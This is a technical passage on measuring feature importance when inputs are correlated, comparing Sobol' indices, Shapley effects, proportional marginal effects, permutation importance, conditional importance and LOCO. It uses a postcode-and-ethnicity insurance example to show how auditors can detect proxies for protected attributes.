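Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, keep the idea of splitting the model into parts but relax the requirement that all the parts be uncorrelated. In their decomposition, a part must be uncorrelated only with parts that use a subset of its variables. The interaction f₁₂ must therefore be uncorrelated with f₁ and f₂, but f₁ and f₂ may be correlated with each other. The index of X₁ is then

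(Var(f₁) + Cov(f₁, f₂))/Var(f)

The indices of all the parts add up to 1. For f = X₁ + X₂, the parts are X₁ and X₂, with no interaction. At a correlation of 0.9, each input's index is 1/3.8 + 0.9/3.8 = 0.5, of which 0.26 comes from its own variance and 0.24 from the covariance.

Chastaing and colleagues tested the method on f = X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂ with positively correlated inputs, using 50 simulated datasets of 1,000 observations. The estimated indices were 0.42 for X₁ (0.28 from variance and 0.14 from covariance), 0.41 for X₂ and 0.17 for the interaction. The ordinary first-order indices for X₁ and X₂ were 0.64 and 0.65, which add up to more than 1 even without the interaction.

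The new indices can still be negative. For the model 2X₁ − X₂ from the previous section, with a correlation of 0.99, they are 1.94 for X₁ and −0.94 for X₂. Owen and Prieur (2016) object in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* that a variable the model ignores, whose index is 0, would then rank above one the model uses.

They also object to the condition under which Chastaing and colleagues prove that the decomposition exists. The joint density must everywhere be at least some fixed fraction of what it would be if the variables were independent. Correlated Gaussian variables fail this condition because combinations such as a very high X and a very low D become vanishingly rare compared with the independent case. Data in which some combinations never occur also fail it. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and the postcode example has the obvious decomposition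 f = X, which gives X an index of 1 and D an index of 0. These indices can't reveal the proxy, because the covariance terms relate only parts of the model to one another and D has no part in the model.

### Rewriting dependent inputs as independent ones

Mara and Tarantola instead order the variables, keep the first unchanged, and replace each later variable with the part that the earlier ones cannot predict. The new variables are independent, so the ordinary Sobol' decomposition applies to them. Iooss and Prieur describe this approach in detail.

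For correlated Gaussian variables, we can do this by subtracting a prediction. In the postcode example, with D first, we write X = 0.9D + 0.436Z, where Z is standardised and independent of D. The coefficient 0.436 is √0.19, which gives X a variance of 1. The score becomes

f = 0.9D + 0.436Z

With D first, the variance splits into 0.81 for D and 0.19 for Z, the part of X that D does not predict. If we put X first instead, X gets 1 and the part of D that X does not predict gets 0, because the score is f = X.

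Each variable therefore has a *full* index, which includes its correlated part and is computed with the variable first in the order, and an *independent* index, which excludes that part and is computed with the variable last (the terms are Mara and Tarantola's). The full index is 1 for X and 0.81 for D, and the independent index is 0.19 for X and 0 for D. In models with interactions, each index has a first-order and a total version, making four per variable. The ordinary first-order index is the full first-order index, and the ordinary total index is the independent total index. The ordinary first-order index can therefore exceed the ordinary total index, because only the first-order index includes the correlated part.

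For other distributions, the method uses the *Rosenblatt transform*, which replaces each variable with its rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, among cases with the same values of the earlier variables. The basic version requires continuous variables, so it does not apply to categorical ones such as ethnicity. Lamboni (2022), in *On dependency models and dependent generalized sensitivity indices*, derives similar rewritings for distributions known only from data and, by adding independent random numbers, for discrete variables.

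An auditor can see from the pair of indices for D that the score carries information about D but that D adds nothing once X is known. With many variables, the results are harder to interpret. Chastaing and colleagues note that the rewritten variables depend on the chosen order, so analysts have to compare many orders. The full indices also overlap. In the postcode example they add up to 1.81, so they can't be read as shares of the variance.

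### Shapley effects

In the postcode example, both orders divide the whole variance between X and D, but in different shares. With X first, X gets 1 and D gets 0. With D first, D gets 0.81 and X gets 0.19. An input's *Shapley effect* is its average share over the orders, which is (1 + 0.19)/2 = 0.595 for X and (0 + 0.81)/2 = 0.405 for D.

For the general definition, let c(u) = Var(E[f|X_u])/Var(f) be the share of variance that a set u of variables predicts. We reveal the variables one at a time and credit each with the increase in c when we reveal it. With d variables there are d! possible orders, and the Shapley effect of variable j is its average credit:

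Sh_j = (1/d!) Σ [c(variables before j, together with j) − c(variables before j)]

The sum runs over all the orders. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised this rule in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members, and Art Owen applied it to variance in 2014. Owen and Prieur list four properties that only this rule satisfies:

- The shares add up to the whole.
- Two variables that add equally to every set of other variables get equal shares.
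- A variable that never adds anything gets zero.
- If we add two games together, each player's shares also add.

No share can be negative, because learning another variable never reduces the variance we can predict.

The rule divides overlapping variance equally. In the postcode example, D predicts 81% of the variance, all of which X also predicts. Each gets half of that, 40.5%, and X also gets the 19% that only X predicts. For any correlation ρ, Iooss and Prieur derive shares of 1 − ρ²/2 for X and ρ²/2 for D. The rule also divides interactions equally. In the independent example f = X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂, each input gets its own 1/3 plus half of the interaction, for a total of 1/2.

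The drawback of this equal division is that one number mixes several effects. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes each increase in c as combining the variable's own effect, its interactions with the variables already revealed, and the effects of dependence. We therefore can't tell from a Shapley effect of 0.405 whether the model uses the variable or only an input correlated with it.

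Shapley effects behave very differently from gradients when inputs are near-duplicates. Owen and Prieur give the extreme example f = 10⁶x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is always exactly 10⁶x₂. The gradient for x₁ is a million times larger, but the Shapley effects are equal, because either variable determines the output completely. Changing a variable's units has no effect on its share either. In the three near-duplicate models from the previous section, where the correlation is 0.99, the gradients differ greatly but the Shapley effects barely change:

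| Model | Gradients for X₁ and X₂ | Shapley effects of X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 and 0 | 0.51 and 0.49 |
| X₂ | 0 and 1 | 0.49 and 0.51 |
| 2X₁ − X₂ | 2 and −1 | 0.53 and 0.47 |

If a developer replaced a protected attribute with a close proxy, the attribute's Shapley effect would hardly change, provided the auditor kept the attribute in the calculation.

The SHAP scores from the previous section use the same averaging rule. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) show how the two are connected in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*. One version of SHAP starts from the difference between the average output among people who share a person's values on a set of variables and the overall average. Squaring this difference and averaging it over everyone gives Var(E[f|X_u]), the quantity that Shapley effects divide. But the original SHAP method, as Borgonovo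 and colleagues describe it, sets feature values instead of observing them, so D would get zero.

### Bounds on the Shapley effect

With independent inputs, the Shapley effect always lies between the first-order and total indices. It also does in the postcode example, where the Shapley effect is 0.405 and the two indices are 0 and 0.81. Iooss and Prieur call this the "sandwich effect" and show that it can fail when dependence and interactions occur together.

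In their counterexample, f = X₁ + X₂X₃, where X₁ is correlated with X₃ and X₂ is independent of both. If all three variances are 1 and the squared correlation is 0.5, the first-order and total indices of X₃ are both 0.25, but its Shapley effect is 0.29. The Shapley effect is larger because it includes both the information X₃ carries about X₁ and its interaction with X₂, while each of the other indices leaves out some of this.

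Lamboni (2026), in *Sharp inequalities between variance-based dependent sensitivity indices and Shapley effects*, proves bounds that hold for dependent inputs in general. For every set of other variables, the method isolates the part of X_j that the set cannot predict, as in the Mara–Tarantola approach. It calculates the first-order and total contributions of that part and averages each over all the sets, with the same weights as the Shapley formula. The resulting *dependent sensitivity indices* satisfy

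main dependent index ≤ Shapley effect ≤ total dependent index

For linear models with Gaussian inputs, all three are equal if no input is an exact function of the others. In the postcode example they are 0.595 for X and 0.405 for D, so the inequalities add no information. The inequalities are more useful in non-linear models, where computing the bounds takes fewer model runs than computing the Shapley effects exactly.

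The paper also derives an upper bound from gradients, which lets analysts screen out unimportant variables with little computation. The bound uses the largest partial derivative with respect to any variable in a correlated group, so a zero gradient for D doesn't make D's bound zero if X has a non-zero gradient. The bound is still useless in the postcode example because it contains the average of F(1 − F)/p², where p is a variable's density and F its cumulative probability, and this average is infinite for a Gaussian variable.

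### Proportional marginal effects

Shapley effects can assign 40% of the variance to a variable the model never uses, which is awkward for an engineer who wants to know which inputs a simulation can do without. In *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) call this behaviour "Shapley's joke", a name taken from earlier work, and propose a measure that avoids it.

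*Proportional marginal effects* (PMEs) also average over orders, but they start with all variables known and hide them one at a time. Each variable gets credit for the increase in unexplained variance when we hide it. The orders do not count equally. The weight of an order is proportional to

1/(T₁ × T₂ × … × T_d)

where T_k is the total index of the first k hidden variables taken together. Orders that begin by hiding unimportant variables therefore get the most weight.

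In the postcode example, hiding X first leaves 0.19 of the variance unexplained, and then hiding D leaves all of it unexplained, so this order would credit D with 0.81. Hiding D first leaves none of the variance unexplained, so T₁ is 0 and that order's weight grows without limit. Herin and colleagues extend the formula to such cases, which gives all the weight to the order that hides D first. The proportional marginal effects are therefore 1 for X and 0 for D.

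They prove that, in general, a variable gets a share of zero exactly when it belongs to the largest set of variables that the model can do without, provided that no variable is an exact function of the others. The shares are never negative and add up to 1.

With two variables, the formula reduces to dividing the variance in proportion to the total indices. For a linear model w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ with standardised Gaussian inputs, the total indices are proportional to w₁² and w₂², so the share of X₁ is

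w₁²/(w₁² + w₂²)

This is the squared gradient, rescaled so that the shares add up to 1, and it does not depend on the correlation. For the near-duplicate models X₁, X₂ and 2X₁ − X₂, the proportional marginal effects are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.2), although the three models make nearly the same predictions. In this setting, the measure therefore has the same weakness as gradient saliency.

Herin and colleagues see the sharper differences between correlated inputs as an advantage. In a simulated robot arm with four strongly correlated angles, the angles' Shapley effects ranged only from 6.4% to 10.2%. Their proportional marginal effects ranged from 4.9% to 14.9%, which made the second angle stand out. This ranking may help an engineer understand how the simulation works. Herin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are too limited to support general conclusions about the measure's behavior.

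### What an auditor can learn from an unused variable's share

The measures give the following results for the postcode example:

| Measure | X, the postcode | D, not an input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| First-order index | 1 | 0.81 |
| Total index | 0.19 | 0 |
| Variance plus covariance (Chastaing and colleagues) | 1 | 0 |
| Full index (Mara–Tarantola) | 1 | 0.81 |
| Independent index (Mara–Tarantola) | 0.19 | 0 |
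| Shapley effect | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| Proportional marginal effect | 1 | 0 |

If a measure assigns zero to every unused variable, as the gradient does, an auditor can learn from it only that ethnicity is not an input. The Shapley effect of D, by contrast, is 0 when the correlation is 0, 0.125 when it is 0.5 and 0.405 when it is 0.9. This sensitivity to correlation, which some engineers regard as a defect, allows an auditor to detect the proxy. Researchers have since used these indices in fairness audits.

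Herin and colleagues recommend reading the Shapley effect and the proportional marginal effect together. If the Shapley effect is positive and the proportional marginal effect is zero, the model does not use the variable, but its output is related to the variable through other inputs. In the postcode example, the first-order and total indices give the same diagnosis with less calculation.

A Shapley effect also depends on which other variables the auditor includes. Suppose the insurer stores the postcode in two identical columns. D then adds to the predicted variance only if we reveal it before both columns, which happens in a third of the orders, so its share falls from 0.405 to 0.81/3 = 0.27. With ten copies it would be 0.81/11, or about 0.07, although the prices and their relationship to ethnicity would be the same. The first-order index of D stays at 0.81, which makes it the safer measure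 of how much information the score carries about a single attribute.

Shapley effects can also raise false alarms. In the previous section's diagnostic model, f = x₁ − x₂, the input x₁ is the signal plus noise, and x₂ is the noise, which stands for the patient's sex. If signal and noise each have variance 1, the Shapley effects are 0.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. Yet the diagnosis is independent of sex, and the first-order index of x₂ is correctly zero. Sex gets a share because it helps predict the output once x₁ is known.

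The same sensitivity to combinations is sometimes useful. For example, a score f = X might tend to be high for women in one ethnic group and men in another, and low for everyone else. If we code sex and ethnicity as −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, X might have a correlation of 0.9 with their product. Neither attribute predicts the score on its own, so both first-order indices are zero. Their Shapley effects are 0.135 each, because together they predict 81% of the variance. An auditor could also find this relationship by treating the pair as a single variable, whose first-order index is 0.81, but only if they thought to test that pair.

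None of the indices can establish proxy use, because every value in the table is the same for the insurer that based its prices on road danger and the one that based them on ethnicity.

### The cost of computing Shapley effects

An exact calculation goes through every order of the variables, and the number of orders grows very quickly. Ten variables have about 3.6 million. The standard algorithm, as Prieur describes it, needs

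N_v + m(d − 1)N₀N_i

model runs. Here N_v is the number of runs for estimating the overall variance, and m is the number of orders. At each step in an order, the algorithm chooses N₀ sets of values for the known variables and makes N_i random draws of the unknown ones for each set.

For large numbers of variables, analysts sample orders at random and set N₀ = 1 and N_i = 3. With 10,000 random orders of ten variables and N_v = 10,000, this takes 280,000 runs. Using every order with the same settings would take about 98 million. Lamboni (2026) also mentions a method whose computation grows with the number of subsets, 2^d, which is 1,024 for ten variables. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) reduces the number of runs to (d + 1)N, where N is the number of random samples.

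When a simulation is slow, analysts can replace it with a fast approximation, called a *metamodel*. Iooss and Prieur tried this on a standard three-input test function. They fitted metamodels to 50, 100 and 200 runs, which gave predictive accuracy scores of 0.78, 0.88 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The estimated Shapley effects were satisfactory with 200 runs but worsened quickly as the metamodel became less accurate.

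Most pricing models run fast, so the main difficulty for an auditor is more likely to be the random draws. With independent inputs, we can combine one person's postcode with another person's age and still have a realistic case. With dependent inputs, each draw has to come from the conditional distribution, such as the postcodes of people with a particular ethnicity, age and income. This avoids extrapolation, but only if the auditor has a good model of how the characteristics occur together. (Conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only among otherwise similar cases, has the same requirement.)

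### Estimates from a fixed dataset

An auditor with only recorded predictions can use *nearest neighbours* to avoid the model runs and random draws. For each person, the auditor finds the people most similar on the known variables and calculates the variance of their recorded scores. Averaging these variances over many people estimates E[Var(f|known variables)], the variance that remains when those variables are known. With this estimate for every set of variables, the auditor can compute the Sobol' indices, Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects.

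Herin and colleagues applied this method to the robot arm, using a single sample of 2,000 cases, eight inputs and six neighbours per case. To see how much the estimates varied, they recalculated them on 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the cases. The longest arm segment ranked first on both measures, with a Shapley effect of 35.4% and a proportional marginal effect of 48%.

The neighbours never match exactly, which causes error in the estimates. In the postcode example, people with nearly the same X have slightly different scores, so the estimated total index of D and its proportional marginal effect are both slightly above zero. The error grows with the number of known variables, because it is harder to find people who are similar on all of them. Querying the model avoids this problem for an unused variable such as D, because changing D alone does not change the score.

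An auditor can calculate the first-order index of a categorical attribute such as ethnicity from the group averages, without using neighbours, as in the earlier example of four policyholders. Chance differences between the groups make the result slightly too high. With five groups and 1,000 people, the estimate would average about 0.4% even if the score were unrelated to ethnicity.

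## Importance of a feature given the others

The total index measures how much of a model's output remains uncertain when only one input is unknown. In machine learning, analysts more often measure importance by how much worse a model predicts an outcome after they remove the information in one feature. Analysts can remove it in several ways, which give very different results when features are correlated.

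### Shuffling one feature

The simplest method is *permutation importance*, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001. The analyst records the model's error on a dataset, shuffles one column so that each person gets somebody else's value, and records the error again. With squared error, the importance of feature j is the increase:

E[(Y − f(X′_j, X_−j))²] − E[(Y − f(X))²]

Here X′_j is the shuffled value and X_−j stands for all the other features. The method needs no retraining and works with any model the analyst can query.

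Shuffling a feature breaks its link with the outcome, as intended, but also breaks its links with the other features. *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a dataset that records sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

Shuffling a feature can create many unrealistic records even when no combination of values is strictly impossible. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are standardised, jointly Gaussian and have a correlation of 0.9. Their values differ by more than 1.34 in only 0.3% of the original records, but in 34% of the records after the analyst shuffles X₁.

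The effect on the score depends on how the model extrapolates to these records. Hooker and Mentch show that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected permutation importance is 2w²Var(X_j) per case, where w is the feature's weight and therefore the model's gradient with respect to that feature. This value doesn't depend on the feature's correlation with the others, so permutation importance in linear models has the same limitation as gradient saliency.

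More flexible models extrapolate less predictably. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had weights of 1, and the rest had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases and repeated the simulation 50 times. When the features were independent, their importance rankings followed their weights in all three kinds of model. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, they ranked above the other three features with a weight of 1 in the forests and neural networks, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. The rankings in the linear models still followed the weights.

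The error in the forests arises because a decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each leaf. A shuffled record with a high X₁ and a low X₂ has no similar training cases, so its leaf contains cases from the region where both are high or the region where both are low. Shuffling can therefore change the prediction a lot, even if the feature is irrelevant to the outcome.

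The error can also go the other way. In *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025) tested XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on simulated data. Two features had a correlation of 0.9 and a true permutation importance of 8. XGBoost's estimate for one of them was too high with 2,000 to 25,000 training cases and reached the true value only at 50,000. In another simulation, five features together nearly determined a sixth, and XGBoost's estimate for the sixth was too low even with 50,000 cases.

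These are errors if the aim is to learn how the outcome depends on the features. An auditor of a deployed forest may not consider them errors, because the forest does respond to the shuffled feature at those unusual combinations. That response could matter for safety, for instance if someone deliberately submits strange inputs, but it is weak evidence about the prices ordinary customers pay.

### A test for extrapolation

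*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) tests whether shuffling has made a random forest extrapolate. For each record, it calculates the average distance to the training cases that share its leaves, since those cases determine the prediction. Before training, it adds a column of random numbers that is independent of everything else. If shuffling a real feature produces larger distances than shuffling the random column, the forest is extrapolating. To get a p-value, it randomly swaps the two distances for each record many times and counts how often the average difference is at least as extreme as the observed one.

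On simulated datasets of 500 cases and eight features, the test gave p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002 for two features with a correlation of 0.75, while the median p-values of the independent features were well above 0.5. The test also flagged two features that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. These have zero correlation but are closely related, so an analyst who only checked correlations would have missed the relationship.

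In another dataset, six features formed two correlated blocks and two others were independent. Permutation importance ranked the independent features last, but the conditional method described below ranked them first. With a weaker correlation of 0.25, the scores were only slightly inflated and the p-values were inconclusive.

The test loses power when there are many features, because the distances between records all become similar. Foote and Krizanc saw this in datasets of 50 to 150 cases as they increased the number of features from 10 to 250. An outside auditor could rarely use the test, because it requires adding a column before training and then inspecting the forest's leaves.

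### Realistic replacements and refitting

In 2008, Carolin Strobl and colleagues proposed *conditional permutation importance* to avoid impossible records. The analyst replaces a person's value of X_j with one drawn from people who have the same values of all the other features. In the pregnancy example, men would always receive the value "not pregnant".

Few people match exactly on every other feature, so the analyst has to approximate, for example by sorting similar people into bins and shuffling the feature's values within each bin. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that with many features the bins must be wide to contain enough people, and shuffling within wide bins can again require substantial extrapolation.

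Another way is to predict X_j from the other features, shuffle the prediction errors between people, and add them back to the predictions. These errors are the part of X_j that the other features cannot predict, as in the Mara–Tarantola approach. The method works if the errors are independent of the other features, so it would fail if, for example, incomes varied much more in some postcodes than in others. The *xplainfi* software package for these methods (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) also provides samplers based on decision trees, which can handle categories such as region. One of them, based on adversarial random forests, takes considerably more computation.

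*Knockoffs*, which Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2015, are synthetic copies of all the features, constructed so that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of originals and copies unchanged. The analyst makes the copies without using the outcome, so they contain no information about it beyond what is in the originals. If a feature predicts the outcome better than its copy does, that is evidence that the feature adds information beyond the other features. Statisticians developed knockoffs to select features while limiting the share of false discoveries, but an analyst can also replace a feature with its copy and measure how much the error increases.

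In *leave-one-covariate-out* (LOCO), the analyst trains a second model without the feature and compares the two models' errors. This requires the training data and the learning algorithm but no synthetic records. Like any method that relies on retraining, LOCO tests the learning algorithm instead of the deployed model.

| Method | What the analyst does to the feature | What the analyst must estimate |
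|---|---|---|
| Permutation | shuffles it freely | nothing beyond the model |
| Conditional permutation | redraws it among people who match on all other features | its distribution given the other features |
| Knockoffs | replaces it with a synthetic copy | the joint distribution of all the features |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | removes it and retrains | a second model without the feature |

### Why conditional permutation and refitting agree

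Conditional permutation and LOCO look very different, but under squared error they measure the same quantity. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, give a short proof. Let μ(X) = E[Y|X] be the best prediction of the outcome from all the features, and let μ_−j be the best prediction without feature j. The LOCO importance is then

E[(Y − μ_−j)²] − E[(Y − μ)²] = E[(μ − μ_−j)²] = E[Var(E[Y|X]|X_−j)]

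The first step works because the error Y − μ(X) averages to zero at every value of X, so the cross term vanishes. The second step works because μ_−j is the average of μ(X) among people with the same X_−j, so the mean squared distance from it within each such group is the variance of μ(X) in that group.

With conditional permutation, the increase in error is the average squared difference between μ at the original record and μ at the redrawn one. The two records are independent draws from the same group, and the average squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance, so the increase is 2E[Var(E[Y|X]|X_−j)]. Du and colleagues multiply this by ½ to make the two scores equal. Dividing the shared score by the variance of μ(X) gives the total index. With other measures of error, the two methods can give different results.

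In an example from Burk and colleagues, the outcome is 2x₁ + x₃ plus noise, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁ but no effect of its own. For a random forest, permutation importance was 6.67 for x₁ and 0.15 for x₂. The conditional version, using knockoffs, gave 3.06 and 0.004. With perfect models and exact conditional draws, permutation importance would be 8 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the conditional version would give 2.88 and 0. LOCO would give 1.44 for x₁, half the conditional value.

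An auditor can adapt LOCO to a fixed model by replacing the outcome with the model's recorded score. The features determine the score exactly, so the full model has no error. The auditor needs only one regression, which predicts the score from all the features except X_j. If the regression is accurate, its mean squared error estimates E[Var(f|X_−j)]. This requires neither queries nor the original training algorithm.

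### Two proxies for the same attribute

Conditional importance can miss a proxy when the model has two of them. Suppose an insurer uses two summaries of a postcode, X₁ and X₂, and sets the score to

f = ½(X₁ + X₂)

Both inputs are standardised and Gaussian, and their correlation is 0.9. The variance of the score is (1 + 1 + 1.8)/4 = 0.95.

The score is half the sum X₁ + X₂ from the previous section, so each input again has a first-order index of 95% and a total index (its conditional importance) of 5%. With free shuffling, half the average squared change in the score is ¼ × 1 = 0.25, or 26% of the variance, which is between the two indices.

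| Measure, as a share of the score's variance | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Free shuffling | 26% | 26% | 100% |
| Conditional importance | 5% | 5% | 100% |

Suppose each input also has a correlation of 0.9 with ethnicity, D. Ethnicity then predicts 0.81/0.95 = 85% of the variance in the score. An auditor who tested features one at a time and dismissed any with conditional importance below 10% would dismiss both inputs and miss the proxy.

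Du and colleagues note that when X₁ and X₂ are identical, both score zero whatever their weights. An insurer could exploit this by adding a near-copy of the postcode to the model, which would lower the conditional importance of both columns while leaving prices almost unchanged. An auditor who knows which inputs to group can reveal their importance by testing them together.

### Evidence on restricted permutations

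Several researchers have tested whether realistic replacements correct the errors from free shuffling. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) modify the method of shuffling prediction errors, which can produce values outside the range of the data. They convert each feature to ranks and the ranks to values on a Gaussian curve, shuffle the prediction errors on this scale, and convert the results back, so the new values stay within the observed range. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted features are jointly Gaussian. They also apply knockoffs on the same scale.

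They repeated Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation 50 times with 2,000 cases. Without the factor of ½, the correct conditional importance of each of the first two features is 0.167 when the two are independent and 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, free shuffling gave the linear models and neural networks scores close to 0.167, about five times the correct conditional importance, and the forests' scores were even higher. With restricted shuffling, the linear models' and neural networks' scores were close to 0.033, while the forests' scores varied more.

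The two papers use the same simulation but different standards for the correct ranking. Hooker and Mentch rank features by their weights, so the first two should tie with the other three that have a weight of 1. By the conditional standard, the first two should rank below a feature with a weight of 0.5, whose importance is 0.044. Restricting the shuffles therefore avoids extrapolation but changes what the score measures, from functional reliance to a feature's unique contribution.

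An analyst can avoid most extrapolation without making this change. Borgonovo and colleagues also tried moving each feature only a short distance from its real value and averaging the squared rate of change in the prediction. This measure gave the two correlated features the same importance as the other three features with equal weights. It is close to an average squared gradient, so it also does not show what a feature stands in for.

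The paper's second test used the Boston Housing data, which has 506 records and 13 features. Guessing the mean home value for every record would give a squared error of about 84, the variance of the target. For a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features, shuffling the feature ZN increased the squared error by about 220, making the predictions much worse than guessing the mean. Its restricted shuffling increased the error by 0.72, while knockoffs increased it by 54. In theory both methods estimate the same quantity, so the gap shows how much a conditional score can depend on how the analyst generates the replacement values.

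SHAP had the same problem. In the same regression, it gave one feature a value of 448 for a home worth 8.8, because it used predictions far outside the range of real prices, including one of −1,000. The neural network and the forest were less affected overall, although free shuffling still inflated the network's top scores. But the forest was the most affected model in the simulation, so an analyst can't assume that one type of model is safe.

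### Choosing what to condition on

*Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) lets the auditor choose which variables to hold fixed when permuting a feature X_j. The auditor picks a set of variables G and replaces each person's X_j with a value drawn from people who have the same values of G. The *relative feature importance* of X_j is the resulting increase in the model's error. It equals ordinary permutation importance when G is empty and conditional importance when G contains all the other features. G can also include variables that the model never received, such as ethnicity.

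If ethnicity isn't an input to the model, its importance is zero whatever the auditor conditions on, because changing it can't change a prediction. The auditor instead looks at how each input's importance changes after adding ethnicity to the conditioning set. König and colleagues prove that an input's importance can change only if the input and ethnicity are dependent given the rest of the set.

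This method can distinguish the two insurers in the postcode example, provided that the auditor has data on actual claims. Both use the score f = X, but claims follow road danger for the first (Y = X + noise) and ethnicity for the second (Y = D/0.9 + noise). The increases in squared error are:

| How the auditor replaces the postcode | Claims follow road danger | Claims follow ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
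| Shuffled freely | 2 | 2 |
| Redrawn among people with the same D | 0.38 | 0 |

For the first insurer, the postcode helps to predict claims even among people with the same D. For the second, it predicts claims only through its association with D, so exchanging the postcodes of people with the same D does not make the predictions less accurate. The gradients and variance-based indices in earlier sections were identical for the two insurers because those measures do not use the outcome.

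König and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 100,000 cases. They gave a linear model three features but not C, a variable that affected the outcome. When they conditioned on C, importance stayed the same for the feature unrelated to C, fell for the feature that had its own effect and was also linked to C, and vanished for the feature related to the outcome only through C.

A score of zero doesn't prove that ethnicity causes the claims. The score would also be close to zero if an unmeasured cause drove the claims and D tracked that cause almost perfectly. It can also be zero if the model fits badly or the error measure misses the relevant kind of dependence.

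The method can also separate permitted from unpermitted influence. In another simulation by König and colleagues, a protected attribute affects the outcome by two routes, one through a variable that the auditor considers legitimate and then the input X₃, and the other through the input X₄. The fitted model uses almost only X₃ and X₄. The auditor conditions first on the legitimate variable and then also on the protected attribute. The importance of X₃ doesn't change in the second step, so the legitimate variable accounts for the link between X₃ and the attribute. The importance of X₄ falls further, which shows that the attribute has an influence the legitimate variable doesn't explain.

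In the example with two proxies, the auditor can apply the method to the score itself. The importance of X₁ falls from 26% of the score's variance with free shuffling to 5% when the auditor conditions on D. If the auditor redraws both inputs together, their importance falls from 100% to 15%. This difference of 85 percentage points equals the first-order index of D, by the law of total variance.

Conditioning on only a few variables can reintroduce extrapolation. If the auditor redraws X₁ among people with the same ethnicity but leaves X₂ alone, the two inputs may no longer match. König and colleagues give the example of two perfectly correlated features that are unrelated to the outcome. Adding X₁ − X₂ to a model doesn't change its predictions on real data, since the difference is always zero, but the model's error increases when one feature is changed without the other. A non-zero score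 can therefore come from breaking the link between inputs rather than from a link with the outcome.

### When a low score is the right answer

Whether a correlated stand-in should get a low score depends on what the analyst wants to know. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, proposes a *trigger index* that extends the idea of leaving a feature out. The analyst picks many random subsets of the features, trains a model on each subset, and retrains it with feature i added or removed. If q is the model's prediction error on data not used for training, the index is

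E[(q with i switched − q)²]/(4 Var(q))

where the average and the variance are taken over the random subsets. A feature scores highly if its presence makes a large difference to the error. With correlated features, the index can exceed 1.

Vannucci tested whether the index separates a direct cause from a stand-in. In the simulation, Y = 3X₁ + 3X₂ + noise, and X₃ = 0.7X₁ + noise has no effect of its own. A fourth feature, X₄, is pure noise. Each of the 500 repetitions used 1,000 cases and 100 random subsets. The comparison method was TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree-based models. When X₁ and X₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the average scores were:

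| Feature | Trigger index, random forest | TreeSHAP, random forest | Trigger index, XGBoost | TreeSHAP, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, direct effect | 1.416 | 2.395 | 1.283 | 2.502 |
| X₂, direct effect | 1.445 | 2.395 | 1.308 | 2.439 |
| X₃, stand-in for X₁ | 0.044 | 0.300 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| X₄, noise | 0.005 | 0.065 | 0.000 | 0.058 |

The two measures have different units, so each of the stand-in's scores should be compared with X₁'s score on the same measure. In the random forest, the stand-in, X₃, scores 3% as much as X₁ on the trigger index and 13% as much on TreeSHAP. The contrast is weaker for XGBoost, where the stand-in's TreeSHAP score is barely higher than the noise's. TreeSHAP describes the fitted model, and the XGBoost model apparently made little use of X₃.

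A stand-in can have a trigger index well above zero. In another of Vannucci's simulations, X₁ influences three other features, and only those three affect the outcome directly. X₁ can partly replace whichever of the three a subset leaves out, so its trigger index with random forests was 0.265. The other three each had an index slightly over 1. When the effect of one of the three became quadratic, X₁ was a poorer substitute and its index fell to 0.050.

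A low score for a proxy is useful to a scientist who wants to know which variables produce an outcome. It is also useful to someone deciding which measurements to pay for, since a redundant feature adds little to the predictions. Du and colleagues accept conditional measures for these purposes, but they propose a different measure, disentangled feature importance, to describe how correlated features share a predictive signal.

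An auditor looking for proxies has a different aim, because a proxy can carry a lot of information without being necessary for prediction. In Vannucci's first simulation, X₃ alone predicts 31% of the variance in 3X₁ + 3X₂, the part of the outcome that isn't noise. If X₃ were a protected attribute and a company based its prices on X₁ and X₂, those prices would follow the attribute to the same degree, even if its trigger index were low.

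## Gradients corrected for correlation

Derivatives take little compute, while the indices and conditional scores of the last two sections need many model runs, synthetic records or extra regressions. Several researchers have therefore tried to correct derivatives for correlation. Some of their corrections credit a variable for the information it carries about the model's inputs. Others only prevent the analyst from querying the model at unrealistic inputs, and these corrections cannot reveal a proxy.

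### Average squared derivatives

A gradient describes one case. To score an input over a whole population, engineers square the derivative and average it:

ν_j = E[(∂f/∂x_j)²]

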